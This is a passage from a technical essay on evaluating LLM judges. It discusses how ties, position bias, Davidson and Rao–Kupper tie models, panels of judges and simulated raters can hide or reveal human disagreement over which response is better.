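Lowering the temperature can create ties of this kind even if the judge's view of the responses stays the same. Suppose a judge picks the first response 70% of the time, whatever the responses contain. Four verdicts, two in each order, will split 2–2 on about 42% of items. If the temperature is lowered until the judge always gives its more likely answer, it will choose the first response every time and every item will be a tie. The estimated effect of a lower temperature can therefore depend on how ties are handled. In Feng and colleagues' study, the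 choice between treating a 2–2 result as no decision and settling it with a coin toss changed the estimated effect on Qwen's accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that when the verdict changes with the order of the answers, the evaluator either declare a tie or send the item to a person. An evaluator who can't send items to people could at least record "inconsistent" as a separate result from a tie.

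The fourth way is to set a threshold on the judgement distribution, such as calling a tie whenever the judge gives A a probability between 40% and 60%. This finds items where the judge is undecided, but as the previous section explained, the judge may be unsure about a fact, or the 50–50 figure may come from averaging out position bias. The threshold also misses split items on which the judge is confident. Even if the evaluator adjusts it until the judge calls as many ties as people do, the ties may be on the wrong items.

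Thresholds also produce ties that seem inconsistent. Suppose three responses have average scores of 7.0, 6.7 and 6.4, and any gap below 0.5 counts as a tie. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats this pattern in judges' verdicts as a violation of rational preference. That may be right if a tie means exact equality, but a judge that ignores small differences will produce the same pattern without error.

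### Prompts that encourage ties

If a judge calls too few ties, the evaluator can prompt it to call more. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five open models judged 1,000 pairs under three sets of instructions. The standard prompt required them to choose a winner. The other two allowed the answer "No Selection", which the models gave on 71% to 84% of pairs under one and 82% to 94% under the other. The study counts these answers as correctly detected equality. But a judge that answered "No Selection" to everything would score 100% by that measure, so interpreting the result also requires a test on pairs with a clear winner.

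*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) makes that comparison with a series of prompts. When people agree that one response is moderately better, a judge that calls a tie loses that information. When people don't commit to either response, the study counts a tie as well calibrated. This is a sensible test of whether the judge calls ties on the right pairs, but a group may favour neither response because everyone is indifferent or because its members disagree. A judge could do well on the test without distinguishing indifference from disagreement.

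More ties can also make judges appear to agree more often. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave the same verdict on 30.5% to 76.5% of comparisons, depending on which systems they were judging. Counting a tie as compatible with any verdict raised agreement to between 86.5% and 99%. GPT-4o called a tie in 32% of comparisons and Llama in 17%. Under the relaxed rule, a judge that always called a tie would agree perfectly with every other judge.

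### Eight judges and a tie option in LLMAdBench

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent judges in *LLMAdBench*, using a prompt that encourages ties. They took 258 chatbot conversations and made four versions of each answer, with an advertisement before it, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions in pairs and answered A, B or tie to six questions, including which version read more smoothly, which advertisement they would be more likely to click and which version they preferred overall. The researchers ran the comparisons once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without that label.

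Eight judges answered the same questions. They were instructed to choose a tie if the versions were equally good or similarly flawed, if the difference was minor, subjective or unclear, or if they were uncertain. The table shows how often each judge chose a tie across the six questions, how many of the human ties it matched, and how often it gave the same answer as the human rater.

| Judge | Marked: ties | Marked: human ties matched | Marked: accuracy | Unmarked: ties | Unmarked: human ties matched | Unmarked: accuracy |
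|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 4% | 47.9% | 2% | 3% | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13% | 20% | 47.0% | 18% | 32% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 26% | 48.1% | 18% | 38% | 49.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 16% | 22% | 46.3% | 19% | 35% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 8% | 13% | 47.2% | 14% | 28% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 7% | 44.0% | 12% | 20% | 46.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 28% | 44.5% | 16% | 27% | 48.1% |
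| Mistral Large 3 | 4% | 8% | 46.4% | 10% | 19% | 48.8% |

People called a tie an estimated 20% of the time when the advertisement was marked and about 17% when it wasn't. A judge's accuracy is the average of its success rates on human answers of A, B and tie, weighted by how common each answer is, so the human tie rate can be calculated from the published accuracies and success rates. The estimates cover only the test questions, about a fifth of the total, while the judges' tie rates cover all the questions.

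On the unmarked versions, Grok, Gemini and Claude called ties about as often as people did, but mostly on different items. They matched only 32% to 38% of the human ties, though this was better than the 18% or 19% expected from random ties at the same rates.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. On overall preference, no judge called a tie more than 4.4% of the time, despite the instruction to call one when uncertain. When asked which version better preserved the usefulness of the main answer, Gemini called a tie on 91% of the unmarked pairs. That is reasonable if the question is taken literally, since the main answer was identical in both versions. But Gemini matched the human response on only 36% of these pairs, so people must have chosen a version at least about 55% of the time. They may have felt that an interruption made the same text less useful.

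The judges' accuracy was 44% to 50%, compared with about 40% for someone who always answered "A". A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the judge was wrong, because the 18,576 human judgments work out to exactly one for each question, pair and condition. If people would split 60–40 on a question, even a judge that always sided with the majority would match a single rater only 60% of the time. LLMAdBench can therefore show whether a judge matches one person's indifference, but not whether it recognises a split.

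Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to treat a tie as a preferred answer whenever the human rater had chosen it. On the unmarked versions, the model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 55.8%, and the share of human ties it matched rose from 22% to 53%. On the marked versions, it still matched only 21% of human ties.

The same verdicts would give a very different tie rate under an order-swap rule, which counts a comparison as a tie if the verdict changes when the versions are swapped. GPT-5.4 returned a tie on 0.6% of the unmarked overall comparisons, but its verdict changed in 23.3% of them when the researchers swapped the versions. Counting those changes as ties would bring the tie rate to over 23%, higher than the human rate across the six questions, though GPT-5.4 would have rated the versions equal in almost none of those ties.

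### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Evaluators often use the Bradley-Terry model to rank systems from many comparisons, but the model doesn't allow for ties. It assigns each system a strength π, the exponential of the score r in the earlier formula, and A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). A common workaround is to count each tie as half a win for each system, but *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) argues that giving ties their own probability is more natural.

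Two extensions from statistics do this. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out the formulas for both. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, has a tie parameter κ, which is at least 1:

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + κπ_B)

P(tie) = (κ² − 1)π_Aπ_B / [(π_A + κπ_B)(κπ_A + π_B)]

The Davidson model, from 1970, has a tie parameter ν, which is at least 0:

P(A wins) = π_A / [π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B)]

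P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / [π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B)]

Swapping A and B in the first formula of each pair gives the probability that B wins. When κ = 1 or ν = 0, ties have probability zero and the corresponding model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Rao and Kupper's parameter acts as a threshold, so A wins only if its margin over B is large enough. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces this idea to Glenn and David's 1960 model. Davidson instead started from the requirement that the ratio of A's wins to B's wins stay equal to the ratio of their strengths, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains.

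If κ = 3 and ν = 2, half of all comparisons between equally strong systems end in a tie under either model. Suppose instead that A has a strength of 4 and B has a strength of 1. In Davidson's model, √(4 × 1) = 2, so the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 = 9 and the probability of a tie is 4/9.

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 80% | – | 20% |
| Rao–Kupper, κ = 3 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
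| Davidson, ν = 2 | 44% | 44% | 11% |

*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) says that Davidson's parameter, ν, "describes the prevalence of ties", so a large value is not a sign that people are divided. If half of people strongly prefer each necklace answer and nobody is indifferent, there are no ties and ν is zero, its lowest value, even though people are sharply divided. If everyone becomes indifferent, ν grows without limit.

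The tie parameter ν also can't show whether people disagree about individual items. Suppose two equally strong systems, A and B, each win 40% of votes and the other 20% are ties. The model's tie rate for equally strong systems is ν / (2 + ν), so ν is 0.5. In one dataset with these totals, the votes on every item might split 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for a tie, and two people would give the same answer only 36% of the time. In another, people might unanimously choose A on 40% of items, B on another 40% and a tie on the rest. The model fits both datasets with the same ν.

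Letting the tie parameter vary between pairs doesn't solve this. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that one parameter could not adequately describe all pairs of chatbots, and added more so that some pairs could tie more often than others. The added parameters may fit the totals better, but they still describe pairs of systems, not people's votes on a prompt. If the comparisons come from an LLM judge, the parameters describe only how often that judge calls a tie.

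### What draws mean in arena voting

Both models make ties most likely between systems of equal strength, and arena rating systems make a similar assumption. In Elo, a rating method from chess, a draw moves the two systems' ratings closer together. If the ratings differ by 200 points, the stronger system's expected score is 0.76. A draw gives it only 0.5, so its rating falls by 0.26 times Elo's step size, and the weaker system's rating rises by the same amount.

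Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether draws deserve this treatment. They used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, with about 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of search systems and 30,000 of models that process images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In a second run, they still predicted every result but did not update the ratings after draws.

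Skipping draws improved predictions for all four rating systems, by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms. On the search data, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer votes.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Voters were more likely than usual to pick a winner on the most subjective queries. This may be because two capable models can both answer a simple factual question correctly, while a poem gives voters something to like or dislike.

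This suggests that draws are a misleading way to find items that divide people. People probably disagree most often on matters of taste, where an individual voter is least likely to call a draw. Arena data can't confirm this directly, because only one visitor votes on each comparison. Another limitation is that a model produced the subjectivity ratings.

The researchers' other conclusion, that draws have little to do with how evenly matched the models are, needs more caution. Draws were about equally common at most rating gaps and only slightly less common (0.89 to 0.96 times as likely) at the largest ones. Davidson's model predicts a similar pattern. With ν = 1, a third of comparisons between equal systems are ties, and a gap of 200 Elo points lowers this only to 30%, or 0.90 times the original rate. A nearly constant draw rate is therefore compatible with the usual assumption that evenly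 matched models draw more often.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a clearer link by comparing pairs of models, where each pair had at least 200 votes for a winner. The more evenly matched two models were, the more often voters called a tie (a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin). Both results can be true, because a difference too small to predict a single vote can show up in an average over hundreds.

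### Separate labels for "equal" and "people would disagree"

Much of the confusion comes from using one label for several findings. Under LLMAdBench's instructions, for instance, a judge gives the same answer whether it finds two versions equally good or considers the difference subjective. An evaluator could offer a separate label for each. The table shows what an ideal judge would return under four designs.

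| Labels on offer | Ten people with no preference | People split 5–5 | People split 8–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, tie | Tie | Tie, A or B | A |
| A, B, equally good, people would disagree | Equally good | People would disagree | People would disagree |
| Response set: every reasonable answer | Tie | A and B | A, or A and B |
| Predicted shares for A, no preference and B | 0–100–0 | 50–0–50 | 80–0–20 |

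The second design separates the two cases in the ten-person example, but it doesn't show which side leads an 8–2 split. An evaluator could ask for that separately. Predicted shares distinguish the two cases and show which side leads, if "no preference" has its own share.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares response sets with forced choice for both people and judges. Response sets come close to a separate label for disagreement, because a rater who selects both "win" and "lose" makes a different claim from one who selects "tie". But a response set records which answers one rater considers reasonable, and a rater may consider both reasonable even if 95% of people would choose the same one.

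The MultiPref pairs from the winner-rate experiment would allow a direct test of the second design. They include 141 pairs that most raters called a tie and 74 on which raters strongly preferred opposite responses. A judge that uses the labels correctly should choose "people would disagree" more often in the second group. Suppose it did so on 15% of the ties and 30% of the strongly divided pairs. That 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the test could detect a difference of that size but not a much smaller one.

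## Whether several judges, or simulated raters, recover the split

An evaluator who can't see a split in one judge's verdict might ask several judges and count their votes. In the home workout example from *JudgeProfile*, 19 judges divided 11 to 8. Asking 19 models costs much less than asking 19 people, but the share of judges who chose the winning response, about 58%, may not match the share of people who would prefer it.

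The count reflects how people split only if the judges differ in the ways people do. For the two necklace answers, the panel would need some judges that prefer detail and some that prefer brevity, in about the same proportions as the population. But models also differ in ways unrelated to taste. One favours whichever response comes first, another uses only a few of the scores on its scale, and the judges in LLMAdBench differed widely in how often they called ties. A panel can therefore split on an item that everyone agrees about, or fail to split where people do.

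### The effective number of judges

Judges that nearly always give the same score add little to one another. Suppose n judges give scores with the same variance, σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average score is then

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For independent judges, it would be σ² / n. The panel's average is therefore only as steady as the average of a smaller number of independent judges:

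effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 count as 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps. Ninety would count as 1.65, and no number of them could count as more than 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

A panel can be good even if its effective number of judges is low. If every judge notices that the Sieve of Eratosthenes doesn't solve the user's problem, their scores will be highly correlated because the judges are all correct. To find out whether judges agree for good reasons, an evaluator has to compare their scores with people's.

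### Three examiners and 26 judges

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large panel of LLM judges includes a minority view. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 essay answers, five for each of three questions. All of them worked from the question, the official marking rule, a model answer and the candidate's answer. The LLM judges included small open models as well as GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus.

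The rule gives each answer up to 10 points, depending on whether its conclusion is right and how good its reasoning is. An answer with the right conclusion gets at most 1 point if the reasoning is "unusable", 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. Three answers to a question about company directors reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decides the matter, an omission the rule doesn't cover. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, while B and C gave credit for the rest of the argument. The table shows the examiners' marks and those of three judges that the researchers studied in more detail.

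| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Akarajaradwong and colleagues counted a judge as siding with the majority if its marks for these three answers averaged at least 5. By that rule, 22 of the 26 judges sided with the majority, three fell in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A. Nano gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5 but the other 5.5. No judge marked all three answers as low as A did, so the researchers conclude that none reproduced the minority reading.

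The threshold of 5 is generous. B and C gave marks from 6 to 8, and only 16 judges had an average in that range. The three judges in the table averaged 5.8 to 6.0, about halfway between the majority's average of 6.9 and the three examiners' overall average of 5.1. These judges called the reasoning in the first answer acceptable, but none of the examiners did. Much of the panel was therefore closer to a compromise than to the majority's view. A reader who saw only these marks would think the answers were mediocre, and wouldn't know that the examiners disagreed about whether they deserved to pass.

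The judges that differed from the rest did so for reasons unlike examiner A's. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three in between, gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the contested answers 7.5 or 8 because their conclusions were right, even though it criticised the reasoning in its comments. Nano's marks correlated with A's at only 0.22 across all 15 answers, so it wouldn't be a reliable stand-in for a strict examiner.

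Disagreement between the judges didn't identify the contested answers either. On those three answers, the gap between the examiners' highest and lowest scores averaged 5.8 points. The gap for the three judges in the table averaged 0.8 points, less than their average of 1.4 on the other 12 answers. Some of this agreement comes from the material the judges shared. When the researchers removed the model answer from the prompt, Krippendorff's alpha for the three judges fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

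The evidence is thin because it depends on three answers to one question and one dissenting examiner. The five contested answers mentioned in the paper's abstract include every answer to that question, but only three combine the right conclusion with the missing citation, and the comparison with the judges uses those three. Agreement among the examiners, measured by alpha, is 0.36 on all 15 answers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.71) and rises to 0.73 without those three.

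We also don't know how many examiners would side with A. If a third would, 26 judges who varied like examiners would all miss the strict reading less than once in 30,000 tries. If only 10% would, all 26 judges would miss it about 6% of the time, and three randomly chosen examiners would include at least one strict marker 27% of the time. The study therefore shows that a panel can miss a reading that a qualified person holds, but not that it misses one held by a third of examiners.

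### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) used far more items. One of its datasets has 1,182 responses to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each response, and so did five judges: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the average correlation for pairs of judges, pairs of people, and pairs of one judge and one person.

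| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but agreed much less with people. If the judges had varied only in the ways people do, the correlations between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person would all have been about the same. On task quality, which covers requirements that raters can check, a judge agreed with a person 88% as well as another person did, compared with 58% on linguistic acceptability. But the correlation between two judges was still 0.112 higher than between a judge and a person, almost the same gap as on hallucinations (0.110).

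We can roughly estimate how much of the judges' agreement comes from something that people also respond to. Suppose people's ratings share one factor, and judges respond partly to that factor and partly to another that only judges share. The first factor then contributes an amount to the correlation between two judges equal to the square of the judge–person correlation divided by the person–person correlation. For linguistic acceptability this is 0.207² / 0.357 = 0.12, about a third of the judges' correlation of 0.356. For task quality the share is about 70%. Real ratings are more complicated than this model, but the contrast explains why agreement among judges is better evidence on checkable questions than on matters of taste.

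The effective number of judges is misleading here because it is lower where the panel is closer to people. Five judges count as 2.1 with a correlation of 0.356, but as only 1.6 on task quality, where the correlation is 0.530. An evaluator who chose judges only to maximise the effective number could therefore end up with a panel that agrees less because its members make more unrelated mistakes.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether averaging more judges would bring the panel closer to people. They held out one person's ratings, averaged the other two people's, and compared both the judges and the held-out person with that average. They report the results as angles, whose cosines are the correlations given here. On linguistic acceptability, one judge had a correlation of about 0.25 with the two raters' average and five judges together had about 0.38, while a single person had 0.43.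 They project about 0.40 for an unlimited number of similar judges. On task quality, two judges were enough to do slightly better than a person. This test measures how well a panel predicts the average rating, so a panel could do well on it without showing how widely people's ratings vary.

Judges also agreed with each other much more than with the human label when choosing between two responses. On 2,430 pairs of answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, the average kappa was 0.445 between two judges and 0.128 between a judge and the human label. But this dataset merges its raters' labels, so it gives no figure for agreement between people. If people were sharply divided, even a good judge would often fail to match the label. In the first dataset, the difference varied by language. The correlation between two judges was higher than the correlation between a judge and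 a person by 0.227 in Bengali, but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

### Unanimous judges and disputed labels

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern with newer models. On seven benchmarks with human ratings, they compared three fast, inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. One of these is TypeSafe's Jev. On all seven sets of items with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For HelpSteer2, with Jev in the panel, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between two judges and 0.31 between a judge and the label.

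The researchers then took the 12 errors in which Jev had been most confident from each of the seven sets. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with an expected 50% if their errors had been independent. The median verdict of a jury of the judges was never clearly more accurate than its most accurate member, because the other members were usually wrong about the same items.

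Some of these "errors" may match one side of a human disagreement. Six of the seven sets have several raters per item. On these, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The label is the raters' average, rounded to the nearest level. If one person rates an essay 3 and another rates it 4, the average of 3.5 becomes a 4, and a judge that gives it a 3 is counted as wrong although it agrees with one of them. In ELLIPSE, a set of learners' essays, 46.8% of the labels were rounded from averages halfway between two levels.

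For finding splits, the judges' agreement on those 62 items matters more than their accuracy. The LLM judges gave 186 verdicts on them, and at least 176 must have matched Jev's answer, since only 10 verdicts in the whole sample didn't. Counting the panel's votes would have made nearly all of these items look settled. But the items aren't a typical sample, because the researchers chose ones where Jev was confident and differed from the label. The human disagreement was also sometimes only one point on a scale.

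### Texts that divide both models and people

Other research finds that models do disagree more on items that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen language models and three people labelled each text yes or no on one question, such as whether it contained negative campaigning or discussed taxes. All followed the same written instructions, and the three people didn't discuss difficult cases.

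The researchers measured disagreement between models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This is the chance that two models drawn at random, with replacement, give different answers. It is zero when all 13 agree and about 0.26 when they split 11 to 2.

| Studies | People unanimous | People split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement between people | 0.075 | 0.250 |
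| Seven with lower agreement between people | 0.085 | 0.239 |

Models disagreed about three times as much on the texts that split the three people as on the others. Those people were the paper's authors, but a separate test with 165 crowd workers gave a similar result. Each worker received the ten texts from one study on which the models disagreed most and the ten on which they disagreed least. Two workers were 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on the texts that divided the models most.

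Much of this disagreement came from unclear instructions. For a study of how leaders discuss an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote fuller definitions and explained how to handle mixed cases. Agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, then rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came to agree with the people almost as well as the people agreed with each other. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

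Disagreement between the models is still an imperfect way to find split texts. The published agreement rates imply that the three people split on about 28% of the texts. Weighting the table's figures by that share puts about 55% of the disagreement between models on split texts and 45% on texts where the people were unanimous. Some of the unanimous texts may also be disputed, because three raters can easily miss a split. But an evaluator who reviews the texts that divide the models would probably find that many of them are uncontroversial.

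The models also seem to understate how divided people are. When three people split 2 to 1 on a text, the same measure gives 0.44 for the people and an average of about 0.25 for the models. Part of this gap comes from selecting texts on which the three people split, because three people will sometimes split by chance on a text that 90% of people would label the same way. A larger group of human raters would give a fairer comparison.

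### Finding a split and measuring it

A panel can therefore help find items that split people without reliably showing how they divide. On the political texts, models tended to disagree more where people disagreed more, but this doesn't show whether the models' majority matched the human majority. Like MultiPref's 39%, the average of 0.25 doesn't show whether the models were slightly divided on every text or evenly divided on some. In the Thai study, the judges missed the minority reading and were no further apart on the contested answers than on the rest.

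The two studies' results may differ because of their answer formats. A model that is unsure about a political text has to answer yes or no, so uncertainty shows up as disagreement between models. On a scale from 0 to 10, judges that are unsure whether an answer deserves 1 or 7 can all give it 5.5. If this explanation is right, a panel will reveal more splits when its members must choose between definite options. Nobody has tested this by giving one panel the same items in both formats.

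The source of the disagreement probably matters too. People and models can both encounter ambiguous wording because it is in the text. But if readers disagree because some prefer brevity and others prefer detail, a panel will reflect that only if its models have picked up different preferences in training. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that judges share a lot with one another that they don't share with people. So although panels have succeeded at finding ambiguous political texts, they may not do as well on the necklace prompt.

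Nakamura and colleagues suggest using a panel of models to decide which items people should review. People first label a small random sample, then check other items on which the models disagree. The random sample is essential because it is the only way to find items that divide people when the models agree. It can also correct the panel's estimate of how many items are ambiguous. Suppose the panel marks 200 of 1,000 texts as ambiguous, and people review a random 100. If the panel marked 20 of those 100 as ambiguous but the reviewers mark 28, the evaluator raises the estimate by 8 percentage points, from 20% to 28%.

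The researchers also propose reporting a range when some labels have no single right answer. Suppose 20 of 100 texts are ambiguous and 50 of the other 80 are labelled yes. The share of yes labels is 50% if the ambiguous texts all count as no and 70% if they all count as yes, so the evaluator reports 50% to 70%. This keeps the disputed texts in the result, but the range will be too narrow if the panel and the reviewers miss some of them.

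### Asking a judge to answer as a particular person

An evaluator can also ask one model to imitate different people, rather than rely on different models to vary as people do. The easiest method is a persona prompt, which describes someone's age, occupation, politics or personality and asks the model to judge as that person would. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found such descriptions can be too sparse or simple to predict what someone will prefer on a particular task. For example, we can't tell whether a rater would like the long necklace answer just from knowing that she is a 60-year-old teacher.

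He and colleagues gave the judge examples of a person's past choices instead. They recruited 32 trained raters to compare pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each criterion had 21 raters, who each made 100 comparisons, choosing "A", "B" or "neutral". For each rater, the researchers gave the judge up to eight examples from 40 of the comparisons and tested it on the other 60. Some prompts also included a record of the rater's clicks and reading times, or the rater's spoken explanation of each choice. The judge first predicted whether the rater would have a preference and, if so, then predicted which response the rater would choose.

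| Prediction method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Four judges without examples, average | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The same judges with a person's examples, average of all settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The spoken explanations helped most, while the click records often made the predictions worse. Some of the improvement depended on using the rater's own examples, since average accuracy fell by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness when the researchers used someone else's. Claude's results in the last row are the best case because the researchers picked that setting after comparing 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information.

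However, *PersonaJudge* didn't clearly beat a method that uses no language model and always predicts each person's most common answer. That method can work because some people say "neutral" much more often than others. *PersonaJudge* was 1.9 points less accurate than this method on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers describe the individual information *PersonaJudge* captures as genuine but modest.

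The method is weakest at predicting answers that differ from the majority, which matter most for recovering the split. On the roughly one in five comparisons where a rater disagreed with the majority for that item, it predicted the rater's answer correctly 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options. A judge that always follows the majority would get all of these wrong. Raters who disagreed with the majority more often were also harder to predict overall, with a correlation between their rate of disagreement and the method's accuracy of −0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness.

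The study of chatbots with memory found that people don't always repeat their own choices, so no method could predict them perfectly. He and colleagues didn't ask their raters to repeat any comparisons, so we can't tell how far 58% is from the best possible result.

### Training a model for each rater

A model can learn more from a rater's history if training changes its weights. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares such training with prompting on two datasets, VariErr and R2, each with four raters who explained their answers. In VariErr, the raters decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In R2, the raters scored how closely two texts were related, from −5 to 5. The table shows how often Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B gave the same answer as the rater they were imitating.

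| Method | VariErr: Qwen | VariErr: Llama | R2: Qwen | R2: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the rater | 47.2% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 20.7% |
| Written profile | 49.2% | 33.8% | 27.8% | 18.0% |
| 50 examples | 53.5% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 27.3% |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 41.2% | 41.5% | 27.3% |
| Separate training for each rater | 63.8% | 51.2% | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The written profile summarised 50 of the rater's own answers, so it was more relevant than a description of age or occupation. Used alone, the profile added about two points on VariErr and reduced accuracy on R2. Training a separate set of added weights for each rater worked best. In additional tests, much larger models narrowed the gap between prompting and training on several measures, so some of the difference comes from the small size of the models in the table.

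Chen and colleagues then trained each model to prefer its own rater's answer and explanation over another rater's for the same item. For VariErr, they paired answers with the same label, so that only the explanations differed. The training made the models' outputs more recognisable but barely changed how often they matched the rater's decision. Qwen's match rate on VariErr went from 63.8% to 62.7%.

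In the human data, a classifier could identify which of the four raters had written an explanation 57% of the time from one example and 96% of the time from the average of 50. Raters therefore have individual habits, but these show most clearly across many items. To recover the vote on the necklace prompt, a simulation has to predict each person's decision on that one item, which is different from reproducing their style.

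The study doesn't compare its models with each rater's most common answer, the baseline that *PersonaJudge* did not clearly beat. The VariErr raters used the three labels in different proportions, so some of the gain from training could come from learning those proportions. With only four raters per dataset, the results also can't show how well the method would work for a large population, or for raters who haven't labelled hundreds of items.

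### When a less accurate simulation gives a better split

Both studies score each simulated rater on how often it matches the real person. This can favour simulations that hide disagreement. Suppose an evaluator simulates the hundred people who split 55 to 45 over the necklace answers. If every simulated person chooses A, 55% of the predictions are right, but the simulated vote is 100 to 0. If each simulated person instead chooses A with 55% probability, only 50.5% of the predictions are right on average, but the vote is usually close to 55 to 45.

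In a similar case from the *PersonaJudge* data, He and colleagues calculated how accurate a predictor would be if it knew the majority answer for every item and gave it for every rater. Since raters departed from the majority on 20% to 23% of comparisons, this predictor would be right nearly 80% of the time, far more often than any of the simulations, but it would predict no disagreement.

An evaluator who wants the split should therefore add up the simulated votes on each item and compare the total with the votes of real people. Neither study reports this test. The same test would also let evaluators compare simulated raters with simpler methods, such as asking a model for the vote share or training a reward model on the full range of votes.

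Even accurate simulations would reproduce only the preferences of the people they imitate. If 30 of the 32 raters in a dataset liked detailed answers, simulating all of them would give a large majority for the long necklace answer, whatever the wider population preferred. To estimate a population's vote share, the evaluator needs past ratings from a representative sample or needs to know how much weight to give each kind of rater.

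## How judges are checked against people, and why the check rewards hiding a split

Evaluators usually justify a judge by comparing its choices with people's. In the best-known example, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 matched human preferences on MT-Bench about as often as people matched one another. A judge can agree with people even more often than they agree with each other, and the simplest way is to pick the answer most people prefer and ignore the minority.

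### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

Suppose 60% of people prefer the long necklace answer, A, and 40% prefer the short one, B. Two people drawn at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 60% of the time.

| How people split | Two people agree | A judge that always names the majority's choice agrees with a person |
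|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60–40 | 52% | 60% |
| 75–25 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 95–5 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 100–0 | 100% | 100% |

If p is the majority's share, the judge's lead over a person is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is largest when people split 75–25. The judge looks better than a human, although its verdicts give no information about the minority. As with the simulated raters in the previous section, a judge that randomly chose A 60% of the time would look worse, even though repeated runs would show the split.

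Using the majority label as the reference widens the gap between the judge's score and a person's. If 60% of people prefer A, a judge that always picks A scores 100%, while a single person scores 60% on average.

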